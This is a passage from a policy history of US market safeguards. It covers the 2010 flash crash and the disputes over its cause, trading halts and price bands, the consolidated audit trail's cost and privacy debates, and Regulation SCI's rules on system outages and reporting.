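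After the close, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. They decided only then to set the cut-off at 60% from the price at 2:40. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold it for $17 did not. The staff found that some firms had stopped trading during the crash because they feared that only some of their trades would be cancelled. If a firm bought shares at a very low price and resold them higher, and an exchange later cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe shares it no longer had.

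### How selling could speed up selling

At 9% of trading volume, the algorithm could sell all 75,000 contracts only once the market had traded about 833,000 (75,000 divided by 0.09). Between 3 and 5 May the market averaged about 2.4 million contracts a day, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At that pace, the sale would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes. For the sale to finish in 20 minutes, the market had to trade about 42,000 contracts a minute, seven times as many.

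The algorithm's own sales were part of the volume it was measuring, so they could in principle make it sell faster. The economist Donald Marron, in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), read the staff report as describing this feedback, in which the first sales raised volume and the higher volume sped up the algorithm's selling.

The feedback loop is weak if each contract the algorithm sells trades only once. Suppose the rest of the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute. The algorithm sells 900 in the next minute, then 9% of the slightly larger total, and so on, until volume settles at about 11,000 contracts a minute. The loop is much stronger if other firms pass the contracts among themselves. If each contract the algorithm sells changes hands eleven times within a minute, those trades alone equal 99% of the previous minute's volume (0.09 × 11). Above about eleven trades per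 contract, volume keeps growing until something interrupts it.

High-frequency firms were certainly passing contracts around faster than that for 14 seconds, when they traded 27,000 contracts for a net gain of 200. It is much less clear that they kept this up long enough to affect an algorithm that used data from the previous minute. The staff's figures also show when the algorithm sold fastest.

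| Period | Contracts sold | Average per minute | E-Mini price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:32 to 2:45 | About 35,000 | About 2,700 | Falling |
| 2:45 to 2:51 | About 40,000 | About 6,700 | Rising |

Selling did accelerate, as the feedback account predicts, but it was fastest during the recovery. So the algorithm's speed cannot explain the crash without the disappearance of buyers. The same orders would have moved prices far less that morning or at 2:50 p.m.

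### Disputes over the cause

CME objected to the report soon after it appeared. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance, the exchange described the sale as a legitimate hedge that made up 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-Mini contracts traded that day. It also calculated that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and that the fund sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising.

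CME's last figure agrees with the staff's, since 40,000 is 53% of 75,000. CME and the staff disagree about what to compare the order with. Total volume includes every contract that fast traders bought and resold within seconds, and those trades don't add to selling pressure or relieve it for long. The staff instead looked at investors who wanted to change their overall position. Between 2:32 and 2:45, sellers of this kind sold over 80,000 contracts net and buyers bought about 50,000, which left a gap of 30,000. The fund sold 35,000 in the same period, more than the gap. By that comparison the order was very large, although other investors would still have sold 45,000 contracts without it.

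The finance professor Jayanth Varma criticized the report on other grounds in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010). He regarded the feedback between the algorithm and the high-frequency traders as speculation, and wanted to see it demonstrated in a simulated market. He also argued that trouble seemed to start after the sale of 3,300 contracts, worth about $180 million, which is not an outlandish trade. This understates the order, because 3,300 was only the position the high-frequency firms had kept, and the algorithm had sold about ten times as many contracts by 2:45. But his broader complaint holds up, because the report explains what happened once buyers were scarce much better than why they were already so scarce at 2:30.

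*The Flash Crash*, by the CFTC economist Andrei Kirilenko and his colleagues, uses better data than most analyses of the crash. It draws on CME's records of every E-Mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before, with an identifier for each trading account. The paper sorts the 15,422 accounts active on 6 May by behaviour. Only 16 met its definition of a high-frequency trader, which was based on trading a great deal while holding small positions. A further 179 were slower intermediaries, and 1,263 were investors who mainly bought.

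When prices collapsed, the 16 firms bought and sold in the same pattern as on calmer days and kept their positions within the same narrow range. The researchers concluded that the firms did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the heavy selling made prices swing more. A trader who never holds more than a few thousand contracts can absorb little of a 75,000-contract sale, however often they trade. The fund's algorithm in effect treated high volume as a sign of plentiful buyers, which was a mistake.

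US prosecutors offered a different explanation in April 2015, when British police arrested Navinder Sarao at the request of the United States. Sarao traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they are filled, to give a false impression of supply or demand. On 6 May 2010 his program kept large sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the price came near. Prosecutors said these orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

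Sarao's plea established that he had manipulated prices over several years, but not that he had caused the crash. He turned the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and had traded in a similar way on many days without a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, studied the whole E-Mini order book, including orders that never traded, at millisecond intervals. They found it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, and judged the staff's explanation consistent with the data. They also built the kind of simulation Varma had asked for, in which a large sale combined with thin buying produces a sudden collapse.

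The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010), the day after the report, that there was "no one culprit", and later research largely supports him. That made it hard to write a rule against the cause. A ban on high-frequency trading would have removed some of the few buyers, and Congress made spoofing an explicit offence in July 2010, when no one had linked it to the crash. The CFTC later proposed controls on automated futures traders in Regulation Automated Trading, but withdrew the proposal. The measures that took effect in the stock market responded to price moves regardless of their cause.

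### Trading halts from 1987 to 2013

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move by more than a set amount. The US introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6% in a day. Automation contributed to that crash too. Many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling index futures according to a computer model as share prices fell, and their selling pushed prices lower. A presidential task force recommended coordinated halts in shares and derivatives, and the exchanges adopted them in October 1988.

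| Start | First halt | Highest threshold | Fall needed for the first halt at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow down 250 points | 400 points | About 12% |
| February 1997 | Dow down 350 points | 550 points | About 5% |
| April 1998 | Dow down 10% | 30% | 10% |
| April 2013 | S&P 500 down 7% | 20% | 7% |

As the Dow rose, a fall large enough to reach a threshold set in points became smaller in percentage terms. On 27 October 1997 a fall of about 4.5% halted trading for half an hour. Soon after trading resumed, the Dow's fall reached the 550-point limit, which closed the market early. The exchanges replaced the point thresholds with percentages the following spring.

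The New York Stock Exchange also tried a rule that applied only to computerised trading. From 1990 its "collar" restricted certain program trades, in which a computer sends orders for many shares at once, on days when the Dow had moved by 50 points. By the late 1990s the index moved that far on most days, and the exchange later had to change the threshold to 2%. In 2007, when traders could already get the same exposure through index funds and other markets, the exchange abolished the collar but kept the trading halts that applied to everybody.

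None of those halts was triggered on 6 May 2010. The Dow was down 9.2% at its worst, short of the 10% threshold. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the crash came after 2:30 p.m., when the rule no longer required a halt for a fall of that size. The rule's drafters had pictured a crash like that of 1987, which lasted all day. By 2010 prices could collapse and recover in less time than the shortest halt, so the rule, though it did not mention technology, depended on how fast people used to trade.

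Some exchanges had their own ways of slowing trading in a falling share, but these did not bind other exchanges. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) described how the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading when a price moved quickly, to let more buyers arrive. Meanwhile, orders could go to other exchanges, where there might be no buyers. CFTC and SEC staff were still unsure whether the slowdown had eased the falls or worsened them. CME's pause on 6 May avoided this problem because it covered every E-Mini trade.

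Regulators therefore applied the new measures across every market where a share trades. Schapiro (2010) told a Senate committee on 20 May that the SEC was working with the exchanges on limits to how far a share's price could move before trading paused. In June the SEC approved a pilot for companies in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every market stopped trading it for five minutes. In September the SEC extended the pilot to the Russell 1000, a longer list of large companies, and to some exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares. New rules for cancelling trades also set the cut-offs in advance, such as 30% when an event affected more than 20 securities.

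The ban on stub quotes followed in December 2010. A market maker in a large company's shares now has to keep its quotes within 8% of the best price for most of the day, and may let them drift a further 1.5 percentage points before correcting them. The limit was 30% for shares outside the pilot. The rule forbids one-cent quotes but does not require a firm to buy many shares at the price it displays.

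The single-stock pauses had an obvious flaw, because they could be triggered only after a trade at a bad price. The first pause, in June 2010, followed a mistaken trade in Washington Post shares at about twice their real price. The staff report had already suggested a remedy. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the two agencies' advisory committee made 14 recommendations, including extending the temporary measures. In April 2013 the exchanges began to replace the pauses with price bands, under a plan known as "limit up-limit down".

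The plan takes the average price of a share over the previous five minutes and forbids trades more than a set percentage above or below it. The percentage is 5% for most large companies' shares and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares. If a share has averaged $50, a 5% band allows trades between $47.50 and $52.50. An order to sell at $45 can stay open but cannot execute. The same rule would have blocked the one-cent trades in Accenture. If the best price on offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Since the band follows the average, a share can still fall a long way on bad news, but the fall takes minutes.

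The revised market-wide halts started at the same time. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its low on 6 May 2010, so the 7% threshold would have halted the market.

All these measures apply to every trade. An investor who telephones a broker is subject to the same price band as a program that sends a thousand orders a second, so nobody has to decide which of them is trading algorithmically. An exchange needs only prices to apply the rule, and it already has them. The rules are still specific about means, because they prescribe the percentages, the periods and the pause, and only software can enforce a band that moves throughout the day.

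### How the halts have worked

On Monday 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in Asia and Europe, US shares opened sharply lower. The S&P 500 was down just over 5% at its lowest, so there was no market-wide halt, but the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 individual shares and funds. Trading in some of them stopped and restarted repeatedly.

Exchange-traded funds were hit hardest. One fund that held the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts briefly lost more than 40% of its price, far more than its holdings did. Trading firms would normally buy a fund that looked so cheap and sell the shares inside it. But many of those shares had opened late or were paused, so firms could not tell what the fund was worth or hedge the risk of holding it. The pauses gave people time to think about each security but took away information they needed to value others. The exchanges later narrowed the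 price bands for the first minutes of the day, which had been twice their usual width, and stopped other markets from trading a paused share until its main exchange had reopened it.

The market-wide halts had their first real use in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% and trading stopped for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, the first three times within minutes of the open. Trading resumed smoothly each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. It fell further after some of the halts and ended 16 March down 12%, as one would expect when investors have real bad news to absorb. A five-second pause had been enough in 2010 because nothing had happened to most of the companies.

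A halt can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China introduced halts at 5% and 7%, with the second closing the market for the day. Both were triggered on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total, and the authorities suspended the scheme that night. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly. In the United States the gap is six points, and an industry study of March 2020 found no clear sign of such a rush. The S&P 500 fell 4.8% and 6.0% on consecutive days in April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, without reaching the first US threshold.

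Price bands are meant to prevent trades at prices far from recent ones, but they depend on software that can fail. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the bands led to trading pauses in about 40 securities. It also made Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, which cost more than $600,000 each, appear to trade at $185.10, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

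### Why the old trading records failed

The preliminary findings on the flash crash appeared within two weeks, but the full report took almost five months. The CFTC and SEC staffs noted that trading took place in microseconds, while the data about it were "neither standardized nor fully automated". Kirilenko and his colleagues could follow every account in the E-Mini because one exchange held all the records. No one had equivalent records for shares, which traded on many exchanges and private markets at once.

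The SEC did have several partial records, which it describes in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). For decades it sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper about trades. An electronic version replaced these "blue sheets" in the late 1980s, but it still lists only completed trades, not changed or cancelled orders. FINRA's predecessor built a record of orders in Nasdaq shares after a settlement with the SEC in 1996, and the options exchanges built another after a settlement in 2000. Combining these sources was slow and error-prone, partly because they lacked common identifiers for matching one firm's entries with another's.

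Suppose a fund asks its broker to buy 10,000 shares. The broker sends an order for 6,000 to an exchange, which fills it, and an order for 4,000 to a second broker, which cancels it a second later. The blue sheets would show only the purchase of 6,000 shares. If the fund had ordered the other 4,000 only to push the price up, the blue sheets would contain no evidence of it. An investigator looking for someone like Sarao in the stock market would have had to know which firms to ask, and then request records from each one.

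The SEC proposed Rule 613 on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, and adopted it in July 2012. The rule ordered the exchanges and FINRA to design a database together and submit a plan, which the SEC approved in November 2016. Brokers and exchanges now report every step of an order in shares or listed options, from receipt by a broker to execution or cancellation. Each report carries an identifier linking it to the step before, and the system joins these steps into a single history, so the whole 10,000-share order in the example would appear, with the route and the cancellation. The system also gives each customer a code that stays the same across brokers.

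The consolidated audit trail treats typed and computer-generated orders alike, except that it allows less precise clocks for manual orders. Like the price bands, it applies regardless of the technology used but prescribes specific methods. The SEC justified it by the speed and electronic nature of modern markets and the number of places where shares trade, but did not limit it to fast automated trading. Exchanges and FINRA declared the system complete on 15 July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

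### Cost, privacy and the plan to replace it

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the database would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA budgeted over $248 million for 2025. *CAT Financial and Operating Budget*, published by the database's owner, CAT LLC, lists two revisions of that figure during the year. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

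Most of the overrun seems to come from the number of messages. The plan assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, but the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Options quotes are a large part of this, since a market maker's program updates its quotes on many contracts each time the price of the underlying share moves. According to the SEC, the median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

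The cost of handling a million records fell from the $3.82 implied by the 2016 estimate to about $1.61, based on the original 2025 budget and the 2024 volume. The number of records grew tenfold, however, so the total cost still rose. When a rule covers all orders equally, most of the work of applying it comes from automated trading, and its cost grows with that trading even if people trade no more than before.

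Brokers also objected that they paid for the database but had no control over it. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs it, and FINRA complained that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers have only an advisory role, although the current funding formula charges two thirds of the fees to the brokers on either side of each trade. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier SEC order on funding. The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026 that stops the database from billing brokers after March 2028. Brokers' groups challenged that order in court too.

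Privacy was the other long-running complaint. The original plan would have stored the social security number, date of birth and address of everyone with a brokerage account, whether or not they were suspected of wrongdoing. The SEC dropped social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, and US customers' names, addresses and years of birth in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed customer details already in the system to be deleted. Regulators can still follow one customer's code across several brokers, but must ask a broker for the customer's name. The changes remove much of the data a thief would want, but they also send investigators back to the blue sheets, which the database might otherwise have replaced.

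In an April 2026 concept release, the SEC asked whether the audit trail was necessary, who should run it and how to pay for it. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the trade association for large securities firms, blamed the current governance for "insular decision making" and cost overruns. It asked the SEC to run the database with money from Congress. By August SEC chairman Paul Atkins was considering this, according to Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*.

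On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613. A new Rule 17a-26 would require exchanges and brokers to send substantially the same data to the SEC or a body it chooses, and Congress would pay for the system (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control*, 2026). The SEC aims to cut the system's operating costs by more than $100 million a year. Comments are due by 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026).

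The proposal has support from groups that disagree about much else. SIFMA backs it, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). So does the American Securities Association. Randall writes that the association's president had called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and warned of warrantless government surveillance. His support is a little surprising, since the plan would give the government the data directly, but the removal of names has presumably made that easier to accept. Paying from the federal budget would also shift the cost from the industry to taxpayers and make the database depend on annual decisions by Congress, whatever the effect on the total cost.

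The proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, according to Legis1, so two firms' clocks could differ by a tenth of a second. Just before the E-Mini pause, high-frequency traders were trading nearly 200 contracts every tenth of a second. At that pace, investigators could not always tell from timestamps alone which firm had acted first. The database would not include E-Mini trades, because it covers shares and options but not futures, which the CFTC regulates. To reconstruct another crash that began in Chicago's futures market, the two agencies would still have to combine their records.

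## Regulation SCI: from voluntary reviews to binding rules for market systems

Price bands and audit trails work only while the markets' own computers are working. The SEC's *Automated Systems of Self-Regulatory Organizations* (1989) describes problems with those computers during the crash of October 1987. On 20 October a New York Stock Exchange system for very small orders failed under the load, and the exchange temporarily lost 8,000 to 9,000 orders while switching to a backup computer. In one market's system, new orders overwrote older ones once the order file was full. The Pacific and Philadelphia exchanges asked members to stop using their automated systems for parts of that week, so people had to process orders by hand during record volume.

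The Securities Exchange Act already required every exchange to have the capacity to carry out the Act's purposes. That duty applies equally to exchanges run by clerks and by computers, but it does not specify how many orders a system should be able to handle or who should check. In November 1989 the SEC tried to address this with guidance.

### The voluntary programme

The guidance, called the Automation Review Policy, asked the exchanges and other self-regulatory organisations to estimate how many transactions their systems could process in a day and in a 15-minute surge. It also asked them to run stress tests and to hire an independent reviewer every year. The New York Stock Exchange had already run a stress test one Saturday in April 1988, replaying the orders of 19 October 1987, compressed into five hours, to see whether its improved systems could cope.

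A further statement, the SEC's *Automated Systems of Self-Regulatory Organizations (II)* (1991), let exchanges use their own internal auditors for the reviews if an outside firm vouched for them. It asked exchanges to tell SEC staff about significant system changes and to contact them immediately if an outage looked likely to last 30 minutes or more. Compliance was voluntary, but the SEC warned in both statements that it might write a rule if it was dissatisfied with the results.

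Every national securities exchange, every active clearing agency, FINRA and one alternative trading system took part in the voluntary reviews, according to the SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2013). In 1998 the SEC also made parts of the policy compulsory for alternative trading systems with at least 20% of the trading in a security. By 2013 no alternative trading system was that large, so the only binding part of the policy did not apply to any firm.

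Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), found in *Information Systems* (2001) that the programme's SEC inspectors generally covered the right subjects and made useful recommendations. But there were only ten of them, and in some years 30% to 40% of the staff left. Between 1995 and 2000 they spent an average of seven days at each organisation.

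Organisations could also ignore the SEC's voluntary review programme. In 1996 SEC staff recommended that the National Association of Securities Dealers, which ran Nasdaq, prepare extra capacity for unexpected demand. Nasdaq's price-quotation system later lacked the capacity for the change from fractional to decimal prices. This delayed decimal trading in every US securities market by three months, and Nasdaq needed another seven months to switch completely. Another organisation had put off a recovery plan for one of its trading facilities since at least 1995, and a third had failed to report at least six outages in 2000.

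SEC staff could not penalise anyone for this, because nobody had broken a rule. They told GAO's auditors that a serious enough failure would breach the general duty to be able to operate, but they had rarely if ever used that provision. They preferred guidance because they expected any technical standard in a rule to go out of date quickly. People now make the same argument for voluntary AI safety frameworks. GAO replied that the SEC could write a rule flexible enough to allow for new technology.

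The auditors also warned, in July 2001, that a terrorist attack on a trading floor could severely limit US securities trading because some exchanges had no backup site. Two months later, the attacks of 11 September closed the stock markets for four trading days. GAO's *Financial Market Preparedness* (2004) found that SEC staff had earlier questioned the lack of a backup site at one organisation in the affected area. Missing backup sites were only part of the problem, because the markets also had to wait for the large brokers to recover.

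By then the SEC agreed that it needed a rule, but it took nearly another decade to propose one. It told GAO that a draft would reach the commissioners in the first half of 2005, and later that "Regulation ARP" would reach them by the end of 2006. When GAO marked its recommendation "Closed – Implemented", it recorded that the draft was with the SEC's lawyers in October 2007 and went back to them in June 2008. The SEC published a proposal in March 2013, after a year of embarrassing failures.

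### The failures of 2012 and 2013

The SEC cited some of these failures in its proposal and others in the final release, the SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014).

| Date | What failed | How long | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2012 | The exchange operator BATS's offering of its own shares | BATS abandoned the offering that day | A software bug |
| 18 May 2012 | Nasdaq's opening auction for Facebook | Trading began about half an hour late; some brokers waited over two hours for confirmations | A flaw in the auction software |
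| 25 April 2013 | Opening of the Chicago Board Options Exchange | Over 3 hours | A design flaw exposed by preparations for longer trading hours |
| 22 August 2013 | The price feed for all Nasdaq-listed shares | Over 3 hours | Too many messages, and a backup that did not take over |
| 16 September 2013 | The price feed for all US options | About 20 minutes | A partial software upgrade |
| 1 November 2013 | Nasdaq's options market | Over 5 hours, until the close | A surge in orders |
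| 7 November 2013 | Quotations for shares not listed on an exchange | Over 3½ hours | A network provider's outage |

The Facebook offering cost the most. Nasdaq's program collected orders, calculated one opening price, and started again if anyone had cancelled an order during the calculation. There were so many orders that cancellations arrived during every attempt, so the program could not finish. Nasdaq's staff removed the check for cancellations, which let the auction go ahead with an out-of-date list of orders and left more than 30,000 orders stuck for over two hours.

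UBS reported a loss of $356 million, which its own systems had increased by resubmitting orders that Nasdaq had not confirmed. Knight Capital and Citadel said they lost $30 million to $35 million each, and Citigroup nearly $20 million. Nasdaq set up a $62 million compensation scheme, equal to about 14% of the four firms' reported losses. The SEC also fined Nasdaq $10 million in May 2013, mostly for breaking its own trading rules that day. So the SEC could already punish an exchange after a failure, but it could not make the exchange fix a weakness that inspectors had found beforehand.

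The outage of August 2013 showed how a fault at one exchange could stop trading in Nasdaq-listed shares on all of them. US exchanges send their quotes to a central processor, which combines them into a public feed. Nasdaq ran the processor for the shares it listed. That day NYSE Arca, another exchange, connected and disconnected more than 20 times and sent quotes for incorrect share symbols. Traffic rose to 26 times its usual level. The processor failed, and a flaw in its code kept the backup from taking over. Without a public price, Nasdaq halted trading in all its listed shares.

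The SEC had been giving exchanges guidance on capacity since 1989, and Nasdaq took part in the voluntary programme. A binding rule would have been more likely to expose the broken backup than to prevent the outage, since a stress test might well have stopped short of 26 times normal traffic.

A backup site is also of little use if brokers have never connected to it. When Hurricane Sandy reached New York in October 2012, the New York Stock Exchange had a plan to trade electronically without its floor, but according to press reports many of its members had skipped the test of that plan seven months earlier. The exchanges closed for two days, partly out of concern for people's safety.

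### What the regulation covers

The SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI, in November 2014, and most of it took effect a year later. It covers the stock and options exchanges, FINRA, the clearing agencies, the processors of market data and the larger alternative trading systems. The SEC had estimated that there were about 44 of these "SCI entities". An alternative trading system generally falls under the regulation if it handles at least 1% of all trading in listed shares, or at least 5% of the trading in any one share and 0.25% of the total.

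Within each body, the regulation covers systems that directly support trading, clearing, order routing, market data, regulation or surveillance. Stricter requirements apply to "critical" systems that have no ready substitute, such as the central price feeds, clearing, and opening auctions on the exchange where a company is listed. The regulation's security provisions also cover connected systems that an intruder could use to get into the trading systems.

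Regulation SCI covers only automated systems, which excludes an exchange's human floor staff, but it mostly lets each covered body choose its methods. The market access rule, by contrast, covers every order but requires automatic controls. Under Regulation SCI, each body must have written policies "reasonably designed" to give its systems enough capacity, resilience and security. These policies must include the capacity estimates, stress tests and backup plans that the SEC first requested in 1989. The backup plans must aim to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption and trading by the next business day.

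The SEC also addressed the concern about outdated standards. A regulated entity's policies count as reasonable if they are consistent with current industry standards, so engineers can update the standards without the commissioners amending the rule. The SEC had proposed listing approved publications in the rule, but moved the list to staff guidance after objections.

An SCI entity must have objective, qualified people review its systems every year and try to break into them at least once every three years. It must also choose the members whose participation is essential to keeping the market fair and orderly, and have them take part in a disaster recovery test at least once a year. This testing requirement for members addresses the problem that Hurricane Sandy revealed.

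The SEC weakened the proposal in several places in response to industry comments. It had wanted 30 days' notice of important system changes, but settled for quarterly reports. It also dropped a requirement to give its staff access to the systems, concluding that its existing powers to examine firms and their records were enough. Regulation SCI does not require a kill switch that would let an exchange cut off a member whose orders threatened the market, although several speakers had supported one at an SEC roundtable after the Knight Capital failure.

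### An outage, step by step

The regulation requires reports of three kinds of event. A systems disruption stops a system from working normally or significantly degrades it. A systems intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a system. A systems compliance issue occurs when a system operates in a way that violates the law or the exchange's own rules, even if it runs perfectly. For example, before the regulation, the New York Stock Exchange's computers sent floor brokers information about the closing auction earlier than its rules allowed.

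Suppose an exchange installs new software overnight, and its matching engine starts rejecting orders on the morning of Tuesday 6 October 2026.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:02 a.m. | The engine starts rejecting orders |
| Tuesday, 10:09 a.m. | The manager responsible for the system concludes that it has failed, which starts the clock |
| Immediately afterwards | The exchange notifies the SEC and begins repairs, and promptly tells its members which system is down |
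| Tuesday, 12:40 p.m. | Trading resumes |
| Wednesday, 10:09 a.m. | Deadline for a written notice to the SEC |
| Until the investigation ends | The exchange keeps the SEC and its members up to date |
| Friday 23 October | The exchange finishes its investigation |
| Friday 30 October | Deadline for the final report, five business days later |

The exchange must estimate in its final report how many parties lost money and how much they lost in total, but the regulation does not require it to compensate them. If the exchange were still investigating on 5 November, 30 days after the outage, it would have to file an interim report that day.

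The reporting deadlines run from when a responsible person has good reason to conclude that something has gone wrong, not from when the fault begins. In the example, the seven minutes before 10:09 do not count. An exchange that noticed nothing until Thursday would have until Friday to send its written notice. This is fair to staff, who cannot report a fault they don't know about, but it makes the deadlines depend on good monitoring and on engineers telling the right manager.

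The exchange has to write the notice quickly, so the SEC accepts an honest best effort that the exchange corrects later. The rules require much less for trivial events. If the fault had rejected a few orders for two seconds, the exchange could have recorded it and included it in a quarterly summary due by 30 January 2027.

### The cost of reporting late

The SEC's 2024 findings about the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, show how strictly the agency reads the exception for trivial events. In April 2021 an outside party told ICE that an intruder might have exploited a previously unknown flaw in the virtual private network its employees used to connect remotely. ICE's staff quickly found malicious code on one device. According to the SEC (2024), they then took several days to tell the legal and compliance officials at ICE's subsidiaries, which violated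 the company's own procedures. After four days, the subsidiaries concluded that the effect was trivial. The SEC learned of the intrusion by contacting them while looking into similar vulnerabilities elsewhere.

ICE paid $10 million without admitting or denying the findings. According to Morrison Foerster's *A $10 Million Civil Penalty for Delayed Reporting*, the penalty was apparently the second-largest the SEC had imposed over a cyber incident. An ICE spokesperson, quoted in Finance Magnates' *ICE Agrees to $10 Million Penalty for Cyber Intrusion Notification Lapse*, called the incident an unsuccessful attempt with no effect on the markets and said the case was about the timing of the report.

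ICE was right that the intrusion seems to have done no harm. If the subsidiaries had reached that conclusion on the first day, they could have reported the intrusion in a quarterly summary. But an organization that can't judge the effect immediately must report first and finish its assessment later. The SEC wants early reports because several exchanges with the same problem may be under the same attack, and none of them can see this alone. That is a good reason for the rule, though $10 million is a lot for a late report of a trivial event. The SEC said the amount also reflected earlier cases against several of the subsidiaries. One was a $14 million settlement with the New York Stock Exchange and two affiliates in 2018, which included the first charge under Regulation SCI, for inadequate backup plans.

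Under the voluntary programme, an exchange that missed six outage reports in a year faced no penalty at all.

### Costs and outages since 2015

The SEC's 2013 proposal estimated that initial compliance would cost each of the 44 bodies roughly $400,000 to $3 million, or $17.6 million to $132 million in total. That is well below the roughly $440 million that four firms said they lost on Facebook's first day of trading. But the comparison overstates the case for the rule. Part of what UBS lost went to the people who sold it Facebook shares before the price fell, so the loss to the economy was smaller. The rule also might not have caught the flaw in the auction software.

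It is hard to tell whether outages have become rarer. The SEC keeps the reports confidential, and its staff knew of about 100 outages in the 2000 fiscal year only because exchanges chose to report them. A later count would probably be higher even if systems had improved, because exchanges now have to report and the definition of a reportable event is wider.

The periods before and after compliance began can be compared only roughly, using failures large enough to make the news. In July 2015, four months before compliance began, a faulty software update stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange for more than three and a half hours. Since then, neither that exchange nor Nasdaq seems to have halted all trading for hours because of a fault. The Tokyo Stock Exchange, which is outside the regulation, lost a whole day's trading in October 2020. This is weak evidence that Regulation SCI helped,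 because US exchanges had their own reasons to spend money on their systems after 2013.

Serious failures have continued. In January 2023 staff at the New York Stock Exchange did not properly shut down a backup system, and the exchange skipped the opening auctions for many shares the next morning. Prices swung wildly and the exchange cancelled thousands of trades. This is awkward for regulators because Regulation SCI requires the backup that caused the failure. The fault that disrupted the price bands in June 2024 was also in a system that the regulation covers.

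### Why most broker-dealers stayed outside

Regulation SCI leaves out broker-dealers unless they run a large enough alternative trading system. The New York Stock Exchange had asked the SEC to include brokers that execute orders internally. Others, including Knight Capital's successor KCG, wanted a narrower rule. The SEC decided to start with roughly the bodies that had taken part in the voluntary programme and the larger alternative trading systems, which it thought posed the greatest risk. It cited the cost of compliance and said it might extend the requirements to other firms later.

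The best argument for this choice is that customers can usually take their orders to another broker, whereas the central price feed has no substitute. Options on the S&P 500 index traded only on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, so when the exchange failed in April 2013, nobody could trade them. But the SEC did not apply this logic consistently. In early 2013 there were 13 stock exchanges, none with more than a fifth of the volume. The regulation covers even the smallest, yet it can leave out a broker as large as Knight, which handled a tenth of share trading. The aftermath of the 2001 attacks also counts against the distinction, because the exchanges could not reopen without the large brokers.

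The SEC's 2023 proposal would have covered any broker-dealer with at least 5% of the industry's total assets, or at least 10% of the trading in listed shares, options, US Treasury bonds or federal agencies' debt. The SEC expected about 17 firms to qualify. The proposal would also have added new clearing bodies and the databases that record certain derivatives trades.

The proposal would also have added duties for the bodies already covered. PLANADVISER's *SEC Looks to Overhaul Regs SCI, SP* reported that they would have had to include the loss of an outside supplier in their disaster tests and immediately notify the SEC of a wider range of attacks, including those that block access to a system. The proposal would have removed the exception for trivial intrusions, so an incident like ICE's would have needed an immediate report even if it was harmless. Brokers objected that the market access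 rule and other requirements already covered their systems.

On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew its proposed amendments to Regulation SCI along with 13 other proposals (Proskauer, *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*). The agency gave no reason, according to Tang and Schmieder (2025), who note that all but one of the 14 dated from Gary Gensler's time as chair. The size of the batch suggests that the SEC withdrew the amendments because its leadership had changed, not because it had new evidence about brokers' computers. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* reports that the SEC would have to issue a new proposal to return to any of these subjects. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have proposed expanding Regulation SCI again.

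Broker-dealers still have to block orders that exceed their limits and, under FINRA's rules, keep a plan for emergencies. But a large broker does not have to report an outage to the SEC within 24 hours, stress-test its systems or have them independently reviewed every year, as even the smallest exchange must.

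## The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading

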